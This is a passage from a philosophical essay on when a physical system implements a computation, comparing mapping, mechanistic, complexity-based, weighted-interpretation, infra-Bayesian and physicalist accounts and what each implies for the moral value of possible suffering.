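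Even with a good theory of logical counterfactuals, the rule might count things that don't perform the computation. A newspaper that prints the result of a calculation would have printed something else if the result had been different, but it didn't do the calculation. Chalmers's definition handles this case better because it requires the steps of the calculation to be present, while Taylor's rule as stated only requires P to depend on C.

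### Restricting the physical states

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, limits which systems count as computing. On his *mechanistic account*, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts work together, and one of its functions is to transform its states according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of, so the same program can run on transistors or gears. Digestion does not meet this condition because its chemistry is essential to it. Rocks and popcorn do not compute because computing is not one of their functions.

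This excludes the trivial cases but makes computation depend on functions, which Piccinini derives from the goals of organisms, including the people who use a device. A working computer that formed by accident and was never used would seem to have no function, and so to compute nothing. That may be acceptable in software engineering, but in ethics it would be strange if a machine's capacity to suffer depended on whether anybody had a use for it.

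Piccinini and the physicist Neal Anderson later set out a *robust mapping account* in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). The account uses information theory to restrict the mapping. As the system changes, its physical states must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the corresponding computational states do.

The clock and dial fail this test because their physical state carries information that the computational state lacks. In the automaton above, B and C both lead to A, so the previous state can't be inferred from A alone. It can be inferred from the clock and dial, since if both are at 2, the system was previously in C.

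The same test seems to deal with Shagrir's three-level gate, which is AND or OR depending on where we divide the voltages. If we read it as an AND gate, low and medium outputs both count as 0. But a low output means that both inputs were low, and therefore 0, whereas a 0 alone leaves open whether one input was 1. The OR reading fails in a similar way, because a high output means that both inputs were 1. Only a reading with three values, one for each voltage level, passes. We could still name the values however we liked, but the gate would have one causal pattern.

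This proposal comes closest to picking a single computation, but it may have a serious drawback. The output voltage of a real logic gate often varies slightly with its inputs, so a sensitive enough voltmeter could recover information that the digit leaves out. For ordinary computers to pass, the test has to tolerate small differences, and somebody must decide how small. Brains are noisier than computers, and no engineer has specified which differences in them should matter.

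### How much work the interpretation does

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson tests the claim that a waterfall plays chess by asking whether the waterfall reduces the effort of finding a move. To get a move out of the waterfall, we would have to translate a chess position into a starting state of the water, let it fall, and translate the final state into a move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use it and needs similar time and memory. If so, the translation performs the chess computation and the waterfall contributes nothing to it.

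A chess computer passes the test because we only have to type in the position and read the move from the screen, and these simple steps would not produce a good move without the computer.

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, put a similar idea into a general framework. They are interested in systems that nobody built as computers, such as cells, brains and insect colonies. One example, from the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, is a network of chemical reactions. The initial concentrations are the input, and the concentrations after the reaction stops are the output.

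Their basic definition is short. Let f be the way the physical states change over some period and g the way the computation's states change over the same period. For each computational state y, let φ(y) be the set of physical states that stand for it, where sets for different y never overlap. The system *emulates* the computation if

f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y)) for every y and every period.

In other words, any physical state that stands for y must evolve under the laws of physics into one that stands for whatever y should turn into. This condition covers every y, including those that never occur, so Putnam's original mapping fails it. The clock and dial satisfy it because the definition doesn't restrict φ.

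Wolpert and Korbel point out that people usually also assume, without saying so, that φ involves no serious computation. Otherwise, in an extreme case, the starting state could already contain the answer, and the physical system would not have to change. They propose limiting the time or memory a computer would need for encoding and decoding. A natural limit is *polynomial time*, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

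It is easy to see what a limit on decoding does to the clock and dial. Suppose the clock is at 900 and the dial at 2. To find out which state of the automaton this stands for, we generally have to start from C and work through 899 steps of the automaton's rules. By then we have run the automaton ourselves. (An automaton as simple as the one in the table has a shortcut, but a complicated program usually won't.)

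Wolpert and Korbel mention one weakness of the polynomial limit: a powerful computation might need an equally powerful encoding, which the limit would rule out. They suggest letting the encoding be as powerful as the computation in such cases, but this seems to readmit the encodings that the limit was supposed to exclude.

The other weakness of Aaronson's test is that polynomial time measures how the work grows as inputs get longer. A single run of the sleepy cat's program on one input has a table of fixed length, which is fast to search. To rule out the popcorn, we have to ask whether the same method of translation would work for other inputs and longer runs. Aaronson's test thus also relies on cases that never happened, so it is less independent of Chalmers's than it looks.

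Wolpert and Korbel mainly ask about the set of all computations that a given system emulates, rather than a single computation, and they sketch a proof that this set is often infinite. The proof starts from a system that can run any program if we put it in the right starting state, as a laptop can. For each program, we can read the system as running that program by considering only the starting states that contain it. These readings apply to different starting states, so the proof doesn't show that one run of a laptop performs many different computations.

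Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, avoid triviality by defining physical computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. The popcorn doesn't compute by this definition, because somebody must already know what the cat's program does to write the table. Horsman and colleagues accept that representations are not unique (physicists can describe a rubidium atom as a quantum bit or as a system with many energy levels), and they require a "computational entity" to do the representing, though it need not be conscious or have intentions. But to explain a brain's experiences, a functionalist would then have to find something that uses the brain to predict an abstract process, and it isn't obvious why a brain would need such a user to feel pain.

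### Branches that never run

Chalmers's definition and Aaronson's test both depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Critics ask how that could affect what the system experiences now. Tim Maudlin raised this problem in *Computation and Consciousness* in 1989. As Chalmers reports the argument, we could block a connection in an idle part of the system. This would change what the system would have done in other circumstances, but not anything that actually happens in it. Maudlin thought it implausible that blocking the connection could alter or remove the system's experience.

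On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a version that uses ordinary software. Suppose a complicated Python program R is conscious when it runs on a particular input X. Since X is fixed, we can work out the values R's variables will take and write them directly into the program, which gives a new program R'. Many of the branches in R' can never run, so we delete them and get R''. When R'' runs, it performs nearly the same operations as R did on X, except for choosing between branches. If consciousness requires the full set of conditionals, R'' is less conscious than R because it lacks code that would not have run anyway.

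Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses the same idea to revive Putnam's conclusion. He imagines a robot, R1, that has the organisation of a conscious being and looks at a red square throughout. He deletes the paths in its program that it doesn't take, one at a time, producing a series of robots that ends with R2, which only steps through a fixed sequence. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must have changed somewhere in the series. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking a path that neither takes, and they all report a red square. Bishop concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. Since R2's fixed sequence is a trace, and any open system has such a trace under Putnam's mapping, rocks would have that experience too.

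The argument is modelled on one by Chalmers, who uses gradual replacement to defend functionalism. In his version, somebody replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. If the person's experience changed from red to blue along the way, they could not notice, because everything that governs their thoughts and behaviour would work as before. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experience stays the same.

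Chalmers objects that his chips preserve the causal organisation, whereas Bishop's deletions destroy it and leave a clockwork toy. Bishop replies by supposing that damage to R1's camera leaves the image of a red square permanently in its visual memory, whatever is in front of it. R1 would then be as insensitive to its surroundings as R2, but Bishop thinks this alone clearly could not affect R1's experience.

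But breaking R1's camera removes less than the deletions do. The program that reads the visual memory is intact, so R1 would still report green if a green square appeared in that memory. Chalmers makes the same point about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. Signals no longer arrive from the senses, but the person's visual cortex would still respond if stimulated. R2 has lost this inner sensitivity, so the damaged R1 is not a good model for R2.

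Tomasik's R'' and the early robots in Bishop's series remain, and a defender of counterfactuals has two options for them. One is to accept the result. An unused branch is a real part of the machine, and a fuse that never blows still affects whether a circuit is safe. But the comparison is limited, because safety concerns what could happen, whereas pain seems to be happening now.

The other option is to require fewer conditionals. R'' has lost its unused branches, but its remaining steps still depend on one another. If a number had been different halfway through, the later steps that use it would have been different too. Putnam's rock doesn't have this pattern of dependence among parts, because his mapping labels whole states of the rock one after another. A functionalist could say that experience depends only on the causal relations among the steps that occur. She could then agree with Maudlin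 that idle connections are irrelevant without accepting Bishop's argument about rocks.

This seems to me the more promising reply, but it needs an account of which dependencies matter. One can keep simplifying R'' by replacing calculations with their stored results until it only prints a prepared answer. If the original was conscious and the last version isn't, the reply doesn't yet identify where that changed. This is less of a problem for Tomasik because he doesn't believe there is a deep fact about where consciousness stops. He gives robust interpretations more weight but doesn't require robustness.

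### When several computations pass

Popcorn doesn't satisfy Chalmers's definition, so the person who shook the bag has not tortured anyone by running a program. A system can still run more than one program, and Chalmers writes that there is "no canonical mapping from a physical object to 'the' computation it is performing". His argument requires only that few physical systems implement any given complex computation, and that whether a system implements a particular computation is an objective matter.

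If a powerful computer ran two conscious programs at once, Chalmers would expect two minds, and he proposes attributing mental properties to a system together with an automaton. He uses the same idea against Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese. The person's brain implements one automaton and the changing marks on paper implement another, so he sees no reason to expect only one mind.

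The two computations in these examples are fairly easy to tell apart, but in Shagrir's gates the same voltages in the same wires carry out both. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir treats such simultaneous implementation as a problem for Chalmers's theory and examines whether other theories can avoid it. He has argued elsewhere that it undermines the claim that running the right computation is sufficient for having a mind.

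The ethical consequence is less serious than the contradiction Johnson describes. If a system satisfied a strict definition for two minds, one content and one in agony, a functionalist would say, without contradiction, that it contained suffering, because one of its minds was suffering. Everyone who applied the definition correctly would have to agree. But the functionalist would also have to count minds that nobody had noticed, and Chalmers's definition provides no quick way to find them all. The robust mapping account might reduce their number, provided that brains meet its information requirements closely enough to qualify as computing anything.

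## The view that interpretations should be weighted

The rules in the last section accept some interpretations and reject others. Tomasik would instead keep every interpretation of a physical system, including the popcorn tables, and weight each one by how plausible it is. A contrived interpretation then counts for very little, and nobody has to set a cutoff below which interpretations don't count at all.

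Tomasik is relaxed about this because he doesn't think there is a hidden fact to get wrong. He writes on his website, Reducing Suffering, that physics is all that fundamentally exists, and that computations and emotions are labels people attach to parts of it, much like the label "table." Someone could imagine a table shape inside any large block of matter, but nobody concludes from this that being a table has nothing to do with shape. Some objects are easier to describe as tables than others, and Tomasik thinks some physical systems are likewise easier to describe as running a given algorithm.

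### Tomasik's formula

As before, c(p, i) is the computation that system p carries out under interpretation i, and V gives a computation's moral value. Tomasik takes a weighted average of these values over all interpretations:

value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i, c(p, i)), summed over every i

The new term, w(p, i, c), is the weight of interpretation i for that system. For any one system, the weights add up to 1. The system can be any part of the universe over some period, such as an aphid crawling on a lettuce leaf. V can be positive or negative.

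Suppose a chip had only two interpretations. Under one it is in distress, with a value of −100 and a weight of 0.9. Under the other it is mildly content, with a value of 20 and a weight of 0.1. Its overall value is −90 + 2 = −88. Tomasik would score emotions the same way, by rating how far each computation embodies fear or joy and averaging the ratings.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Tomasik quotes, also prefers a gradient to a sharp division between more and less natural realisations. But he applies the gradient only to systems that have the right inputs and outputs, so a bag of popcorn would probably not receive a weight.

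### Simplicity and algorithm detectors

Tomasik sets the weight w mainly by how simple the interpretation is. In an ordinary computer, the same range of voltages stands for 1 throughout the machine, so one short rule covers all of it. Someone who wants to interpret the machine as running a different program can decide separately for each location whether a high voltage means 1 or 0. But their interpretation would then have to list all those decisions, and the list would itself contain the program they claim to have found in the machine.

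One way to measure this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. For an interpretation, Tomasik suggests using the shortest program that takes in a complete description of the physical system and puts out the state of the computation at every time step. If that program is K bits long, the weight is proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit halves it. An interpretation that needs 1,000 more bits than its rival, about as much as 125 characters of text, gets less weight by a factor of roughly 10^301. (The length depends on the programming language, or reference machine, and some rankings flip when it changes.)

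Weighting interpretations by length offers an answer to Johnson's popcorn example. If the shortest interpretation under which the popcorn runs the genocidal program is a million bits longer than the simplest interpretation of the popcorn, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10^301,030. No plausible V could make up for that. Shaking the bag is monstrous under the genocidal interpretation, but that interpretation contributes almost nothing to the total.

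The general approach comes from Paul Almond, whose series of online essays on minds and computation describes *algorithm detectors*, programs that take in a physical system and put out an algorithm. If a short detector finds an algorithm in a system, many other detectors should find it too, but if finding it takes a very long detector, the detectors that succeed are rare. If we write a detector by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance that it begins with one particular string of K bits is 2^−K, which makes 2^−K a natural weight.

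Almond defended the idea in 2009 in the comments under steven0461's *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009). Another commenter, SilasBarta, argued that an interpreter complicated enough to find WordStar in a wall is itself running WordStar, and that the wall is background noise. He proposed a test based on mutual information, on which a system partly implements an algorithm if learning what the system does gives us information about the algorithm's results. Almond replied that he had once held this view, but that finding a person's mind in a living brain also takes a program, though a much shorter one. He asked whether the person with the brain is "not all there" if the program's work detracts from what it finds.

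This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. We can predict much of what a mind will do next from the brain's present state, but the wall's state doesn't help us predict what WordStar will do next, however long the two finders are. But mutual information comes in degrees, so SilasBarta's test would also produce something like a weight.

Almond's better argument concerns a mind that runs in a virtual world and gradually encrypts itself, becoming slightly harder to detect with each step. He asks when the mind stops existing. He thinks it would be arbitrary to choose the point at which the program needed to find the mind becomes as long as the mind's own program. He prefers to say that the mind's *measure*, the extent to which it exists, shrinks steadily.

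Almond supports this with a bet. Suppose there are two simulations of you, one about to see a red ball in a box and the other a blue ball, and somebody keeps making the second simulation harder to find. If you grow steadily less confident of seeing blue without ever ruling it out, you have accepted Almond's view. If you rule it out at some step, you have to say which step. You could also keep the odds even throughout, because both minds exist. Almond allows even odds only when the two situations are exactly alike, which real ones never are. That is a weak reason for rejecting even odds, because a difference between two situations doesn't by itself make one of them more likely.

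Almond says that a mind with less measure would not feel any different, but in Tomasik's formula its suffering counts for less. If hiding a mind lowers its weight, a torturer could make his crime nearly negligible by encrypting the victim, even though the victim would feel no better. Tomasik may be able to accept this, since he denies that there is a further fact about how the victim feels. Anyone who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels will find it much harder to accept.

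Weights can also bring back the dependence on materials that functionalists wanted to remove. Leuenberger (2021) argues in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* that a realistic digital emulation of a brain would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the biological original, even though the two are functionally equivalent.

### Reliability, robustness and naturalness

Tomasik weights interpretations by reliability as well as simplicity. Chalmers objected that Putnam's rock would not have followed the computation's sequence of states if its surroundings had been slightly different. Tomasik treats this as a matter of degree, so an interpretation gets less weight the less reliably the system follows the computation's rules.

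His example of a reliable interpretation is a model of a dog's brain. If the model shows that the dog's thirst signals are active, we can predict that the dog will soon look for its water bowl. Someone might claim to find the same signals among the molecules of a wall, but this would not help them predict where any molecule will go next.

An interpretation also gets more weight if it is counterfactually robust, meaning that it would still hold if the inputs had been different. Reducing Suffering gives the example of a program that checks for wind in London. If there is wind, Santa Claus must appear in New York, and if there is none, the Earth must go round the Sun. On a calm day, the world does what the program requires, but Tomasik gives this interpretation little weight because Santa would not have appeared if the wind had blown. If Santa would have appeared, Tomasik would give the interpretation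 more weight, even though the events of the calm day would be the same.

Setting the weight w to zero whenever any branch of the computation would have failed gives roughly Chalmers's definition. Tomasik rejects this rule because of his argument about deleting branches that never run. Under his formula, deleting those branches lowers the weight a little, and no single deletion has to end a mind.

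Tomasik also considers whether some representations are more natural than others. Putting one atom next to another is a fairly direct implementation of 1 + 1 = 2, and a neuron's firing rate represents a magnitude more directly than a string of binary digits does. He doubts that naturalness adds much to simplicity as a criterion, since a mapping that involves binary conventions is already longer. Natural quantities can be ambiguous too. According to one hypothesis, bursts of dopamine signal that a reward was better than expected and bursts of serotonin that it was worse, but the two roles could just as easily have been reversed. Godfrey-Smith proposes further criteria, and Tomasik warns that some of them may bring back the physical requirements that functionalism was supposed to do without.

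Together, the criteria can sometimes decide between interpretations that a single operation cannot distinguish. Suppose a machine that learns from rewards takes the same action three times, receives 0011, 0110 and 0111, and continues. The next three times, it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and it avoids the action from then on. If the rewards are ordinary binary numbers, they are 3, 6 and 7, followed by 15, 11 and 8, so the machine gave up the action just after its rewards increased. Under the usual convention for negative numbers, the later rewards are −1, −5 and −8, and the machine's behaviour makes sense. The all-positive reading remains possible, but it gets less weight because it needs a more complicated explanation.

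The weights are most useful for choosing between the two conventions. That choice determines whether the machine was being rewarded or punished, and so possibly whether V is positive or negative. Stoica is right that the bits alone don't settle the choice, but the rest of the machine's behaviour makes one reading much more plausible.

### Too simple or too detailed

Tomasik finds two difficulties with his own proposal. One is that weights of 2^−K strongly favour trivial computations. For example, every physical process implements an automaton that moves from one state to another on any input, since we can call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. This rule is very short, so it gets a high weight. The implementation is even counterfactually robust, because noon arrives whatever else happens. Computations that last only a few steps also get high weights,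 because even a contrived table for them is short.

Because the weights for each system add up to 1, giving more weight to trivial computations leaves less for interesting ones. Most of the weight of a human brain would go to automata that do next to nothing, and the computation we would call the person's mind would get a tiny share. Tomasik suggests that V may be so small for simple computations that they don't dominate the total. But he also considers accepting that they do dominate it, which would affect any attempt to add up value across the universe.

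Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. If the laws of physics are simple, a fairly short program could start from a simple initial state, apply the laws, and eventually produce animals with nervous systems. An interpreter could use a rock's successive states to count off the steps of this program. The interpretation would be short, so it would have a fairly high weight, even though the rock would serve only as a clock. Wolpert and Korbel's limits on the time needed for encoding and decoding would exclude this interpretation. A weighted version could penalise running time as well as length, but somebody would have to decide how many steps should count as much as one bit of length.

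To counter the bias towards trivial computations, Reducing Suffering considers rewarding interpretations that account for what the system does. We pretend that some computation c, under interpretation i, generated the physical system p, and ask how probable this is given what we observe. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence,

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i)

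The last term, P(c, i), is the probability of a computation and interpretation before we look at the system, and it is higher for simple ones. P(p | c, i) measures how well the computation predicts the physical details. If any voltage below 0.5 counts as 0, then we can't tell from a circuit being at 0 whether its voltage is 0.1 or 0.4, so an ordinary program predicts the physics only loosely. The automaton that changes state at noon predicts almost nothing. The product of the two terms might therefore be highest for a computation between the trivial and the extremely detailed.

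But scientists also choose between theories this way, by weighing simplicity against fit, and with enough data, fit matters more than simplicity. If the system runs for long enough, the best computation may simply be the laws of physics, with every particle interpreted as itself. Tomasik accepts this as a reasonable answer to what the system computes, but it leaves his original problem unsolved, because a functionalist wants to describe the system as something like an agent, without the details of every quark.

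Weighting interpretations by simplicity alone favours computations with far too little structure to be a mind, and adding fit favours ones with far too much. Proponents of weighting therefore have to specify which level of detail matters. Chalmers proposes a level just fine enough to determine what the system is able and disposed to do. Tomasik asks what counts as doing something, since a brain moves muscles but also disturbs nearby electromagnetic fields and emits antineutrinos when the carbon-14 in its neurons decays.

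### Finding preferences in a cellular automaton

Interpretations can be weighted without mentioning computations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, derives preferences directly from physical patterns. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Economists who state it formally begin with a list of agents, each with a *utility function* that gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The physical world comes with no such list, so Oesterheld has to say which objects are agents and what each wants.

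He replaces physics with a cellular automaton, a set of cells that are each in one of a few states, with a rule that determines every cell's next state. The best known is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules on a grid of live and dead cells produce patterns that move and multiply. A *structure* is any finite set of cells with their current states. A *history* is everything that happens in the automaton from beginning to end.

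To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines coming across a very odd organism and placing it in different environments. If some quantity goes up wherever we put it, the organism may be trying to increase that quantity. However, disorder increases almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so an increase in disorder tells us little. He captures this reasoning with Bayes' theorem. Writing s for a structure at a given time and u for a utility function,

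P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximise u would have chosen the structure s. If a million structures would serve u equally well, each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, so finding one of them is weak evidence for u. P(u) is the plausibility of u before we examine the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions. This penalises goals tailored to fit whatever the structure happens to do. P(s) is the overall probability of the structure.

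The welfare of a structure is then the average of u(h) over all utility functions, weighted by P(u | s), where h is the actual history. Summing this over every structure and time step gives the value of the whole history. Oesterheld doesn't need to decide beforehand which structures are agents. He expects a meaningless clump of cells to get a high probability only for utility functions that assign every history the same number, and these make no difference to any decision. Like Tomasik, he denies that there is a true utility function for the probabilities to describe. Tomasik says that early drafts of Oesterheld's paper may have influenced him.

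Oesterheld's utility functions apply directly to physical histories, so nobody has to decide whether a cell means 0 or 1, and Shagrir's gates raise no problem. But he finds only what a structure seems to aim at, so anyone who cares about pain itself would have to assume that pain always shows up in a creature's goals. The sum also includes every overlapping structure, so a brain counts once as a whole and again without a few of its cells, much as Percy feared.

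Oesterheld acknowledges that his formula has limits he hasn't yet overcome. Nobody can compute it, even for a toy automaton, because it ranges over all possible utility functions and uses a measure of simplicity that no program can calculate. To apply it to our world, we would need to translate it into actual physics and know the state of every particle. P(s | u) requires an agreed account of rational choice, which decision theorists don't have. The functions u and 2u express the same preferences, but the second counts twice as much in the sum, and he sets this problem aside. The sum may also fail to converge, though he thinks we could often still compare two histories.

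He also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the comparison. This resembles Tomasik's problem with trivial computations, but is harder to investigate because nobody can calculate the formula.

### The bridge transform

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) assigns value only to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes themselves. The theory aims to describe an ideal agent that is part of the universe it reasons about, and such an agent needs a way to tell which computations the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel's method, the *bridge transform*, starts from an agent's beliefs about how physics and computation are connected, and it assigns no weights to mappings.

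Their starting point is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a theory for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, instead of the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent has, and chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

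Different complete lists of what every program outputs might give 7 × 9 as 63, 16 or 42. Only one complete list is correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation can't rule out the others. A hypothesis in this theory connects the lists with physical states. For example, under one hypothesis, a lamp is on if a certain program outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0. The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and returns beliefs about which lists the physical facts leave open. Roughly, lists stay open together if we could swap one for another without changing the physical facts, and the hypothesis would still allow the result.

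The universe is running a program if every list left open gives the same output for it. If the lists disagree, the universe is running at most part of the program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later post on the theory, explains that the universe would not be running 7 × 9 only if nobody had ever entered it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

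The answer can also be a matter of probability. Suppose the lamp is unreliable and comes on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability of the program *not* running is then at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. This limit would be 1 if the lamp behaved identically in both cases, and 0 if it always revealed the output.

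This is close to Taylor's rule, but it offers an answer to Johnson's objection that nobody could say what it means for a computation to have a different output. The agent doesn't yet know the output, so it can consider several. Kosoy and Appel need infra-Bayesian uncertainty for this. They say that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses the transform fails, implying that more or less every program is always running.

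The theory also shares a weakness with Taylor's rule, since a newspaper that prints the result of a calculation depends on that result too. Kosoy and Appel can tolerate this because they ask only whether the universe runs a program, not which object runs it. But then a second, identical run of a program adds nothing, because the first run had already fixed its output. Someone who thinks that torturing two identical minds is worse than torturing one would have to add that claim to the theory separately.

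### Why the agent cannot object to a computation

The original bridge transform can show that a program is running but can never rule out that one is. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on a further program. Suppose an agent wants to prevent a computation that amounts to agony, and judges every plan by the worst case its beliefs allow. Those beliefs always allow that the agony is already running, so the worst case includes it whatever the agent does. The agent then has no reason to choose a plan that avoids the agony.

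Kosoy and Appel therefore require an agent's values to be *monotonic*, which means, roughly, that running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about its two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience lowest and having both highest, so it can't dislike the red room so much that it would prefer to experience nothing.

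The consequences are strange. The destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad, however much misery it contains. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome. If it has several copies, its loss depends only on the copy that is best off, so any number of the others could be in torment without changing that loss.

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that people don't have such values. They suggest that humans may not be the perfect physicalists the theory describes, or that we should accept the odd conclusions. They also make the stranger suggestion that no agent can be certain death is the end, so someone who prefers death to torment may be giving some probability to an afterlife. About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory.

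The two authors argue that an AI which adopted a person's values in this form might still do little harm. It would make bad choices mainly when it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse, and by then a great deal must already have gone wrong. This does little to reassure people whose main concern is preventing vast suffering, because the futures they fear most are worse than the destruction of everything.

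*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, whose author credits Kosoy with all the mathematics, removes the restriction. It introduces a *conservative* bridge transform, which assumes no more running computations than the hypothesis requires. An agent that uses it can conclude that a program isn't running, so it can try to prevent it from running. The agent could also avoid harming simulated people while it reasons, since one can tell that somebody would hate being caught in a thunderstorm without simulating their brain in one.

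This change has a drawback that Kosoy and Appel foresaw in 2021, when they considered a similar one and expected it to interfere with learning. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a program's output or about any physical effects it might have. The conservative transform returns the answer, with certainty, that nothing physical depends on the program. If the agent then becomes certain of the output, the transform returns the answer that the program is running, a possibility it had excluded when the agent knew less. This seems backwards in ethics, because an agent that was completely ignorant of how a creature's nervous system relates to any program would conclude that no program was running there, and so that nothing in it could suffer.

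### What each proposal leaves to convention

All three proposals can replace Johnson's "both yes and no" with a single verdict, once somebody has made certain choices.

| Proposal | What receives a weight or probability | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | Interpretations of a system as a computation | The importance of each criterion, the reference machine, and V |
| Oesterheld | Utility functions that a structure might serve | The plausibility of each utility function, its scale, and the standard of rational choice |
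| Kosoy and Appel | Hypotheses that connect programs with physics | The initial probabilities of the hypotheses, the agent's values, and the version of the bridge transform |

Tomasik is content with this because he regards the weights as part of an ethical view and would adjust them if the results seemed wrong. Oesterheld calls his starting probabilities "ultimately subjective", although he thinks there are standard ways to choose them. On both views, two people who choose different weights or probabilities can reach different values for the same animal without either being mistaken. A clean mapping was supposed to rule out this kind of disagreement, though the two people could now identify exactly which choice they disagree about.

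Kosoy and Appel hope to reduce the number of choices. One way to do this would be to list the properties that any bridge transform should have and prove that only one transform has them all. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* leaves this to future research, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to physics, describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

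Even a unique transform would start from an agent's beliefs. If the agent's hypothesis assumes some fact about a program's output, the transform always counts that fact as physically present. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes it subjective which computations the universe runs. They tentatively reply that once an agent has learned a fact, its memory is a physical record of that fact, so anyone who knows what the agent has learned must agree that the fact is now present in the universe. But they would only be agreeing about the agent's memory. If the agent was trying to find out whether a crab was in pain, the record doesn't show that the same computation was running in the crab.

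## The view that moral value lies in physical properties

Johnson would deal with the popcorn by defining moral value without reference to computations. He argues that if we start from physics, our conclusions are sure to "compile" to physics, much as a correct program compiles to machine instructions. If pain were a certain arrangement of particles or fields, a complete physical description of the bag would settle whether it contained pain. He thinks claims about computations never compile, because somebody must first supply a table matching physical states to computational ones. He allows a possible exception for constructor theory, which restates physics in terms of which transformations are possible. It might define physics and computation together, but he thinks the result would still just be physics.

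This is a reason to want a physical theory of value, but it leaves open which physical property the theory should be based on. Johnson thinks the way to find out is to build such a theory. He compares doubts about formal theories of consciousness to medieval arguments about whether alchemy could be made systematic, which people eventually settled by inventing chemistry.

### What counts as a C-fibre

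The most familiar physical candidate for pain is the firing of C-fibres. Tomasik argues on Reducing Suffering that "C-fibre" is as open to interpretation as "algorithm". If a C-fibre is anything with the right structure, any chunk of matter contains C-fibres that we can carve out in our imagination, like Tomasik's tables. If we carve the matter up in a suitable way at each moment, we get C-fibres that fire.

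A physicalist can reply that real C-fibres contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. But so does muscle, and a contrived mapping could assign a muscle's atoms to the places they would occupy in a nerve. The physicalist can then require that the right atoms actually be arranged in the right structure. Tomasik accepts that this may rule out contrived mappings, but the definition is now so narrow that it might exclude an animal whose pain depended on slightly different chemistry. He finds the same trade-off in dictionaries and legal codes, where narrowing a definition to exclude unimportant things also excludes some important ones.

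He also doubts that functionalism and physicalism are rivals, because a functional description can be as detailed as we like. If it covers how every molecule in a neuron interacts with the others, only a biological neuron will satisfy it (contrived readings aside), so the functionalist requires the same materials as the physicalist.

So giving up functionalism does not by itself remove the need for interpretation. Tomasik's objection is less effective against Johnson, who doesn't identify pain with C-fibres. Physicists can measure charge or field strength without deciding which structures to pick out of a block of matter, and a property defined directly in those terms would avoid the objection. But Johnson has to find such a property and explain how it relates to pain.

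### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends Johnson's negative claim, that nothing in physics determines what a system computes. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that computation is a description of physical processes and cannot produce consciousness. He states that his findings do not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

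Voltages vary continuously, and a transistor settles near certain values on its own. Lerchner argues that these voltages become symbols only when someone sets up a finite alphabet and treats a whole range of voltages as the same letter. He calls this step *alphabetization* and the person who performs it the *mapmaker*. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, for example, is a physical event but does not affect the computation, because both values count as 1. The mapmaker must already be conscious, because on Lerchner's view concepts such as "red" come from experiences of red. He concludes that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation, so functionalists who derive consciousness from computation have the order backwards.

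His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series can be decoded as a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of share prices, depending on the decoding key. Nothing about the voltages makes one of these readings better than the others.

This repeats Putnam's rock argument and has the same weakness, because it considers only a single run. As *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* replies, if we change one part of a real mechanism, the other parts respond in the same way whether we call the voltages notes or prices. *From Maps to Metabolism* sides with Lerchner, arguing that someone still has to choose the states and the system's boundaries. It also finds most of his claims in earlier writers, including Searle.

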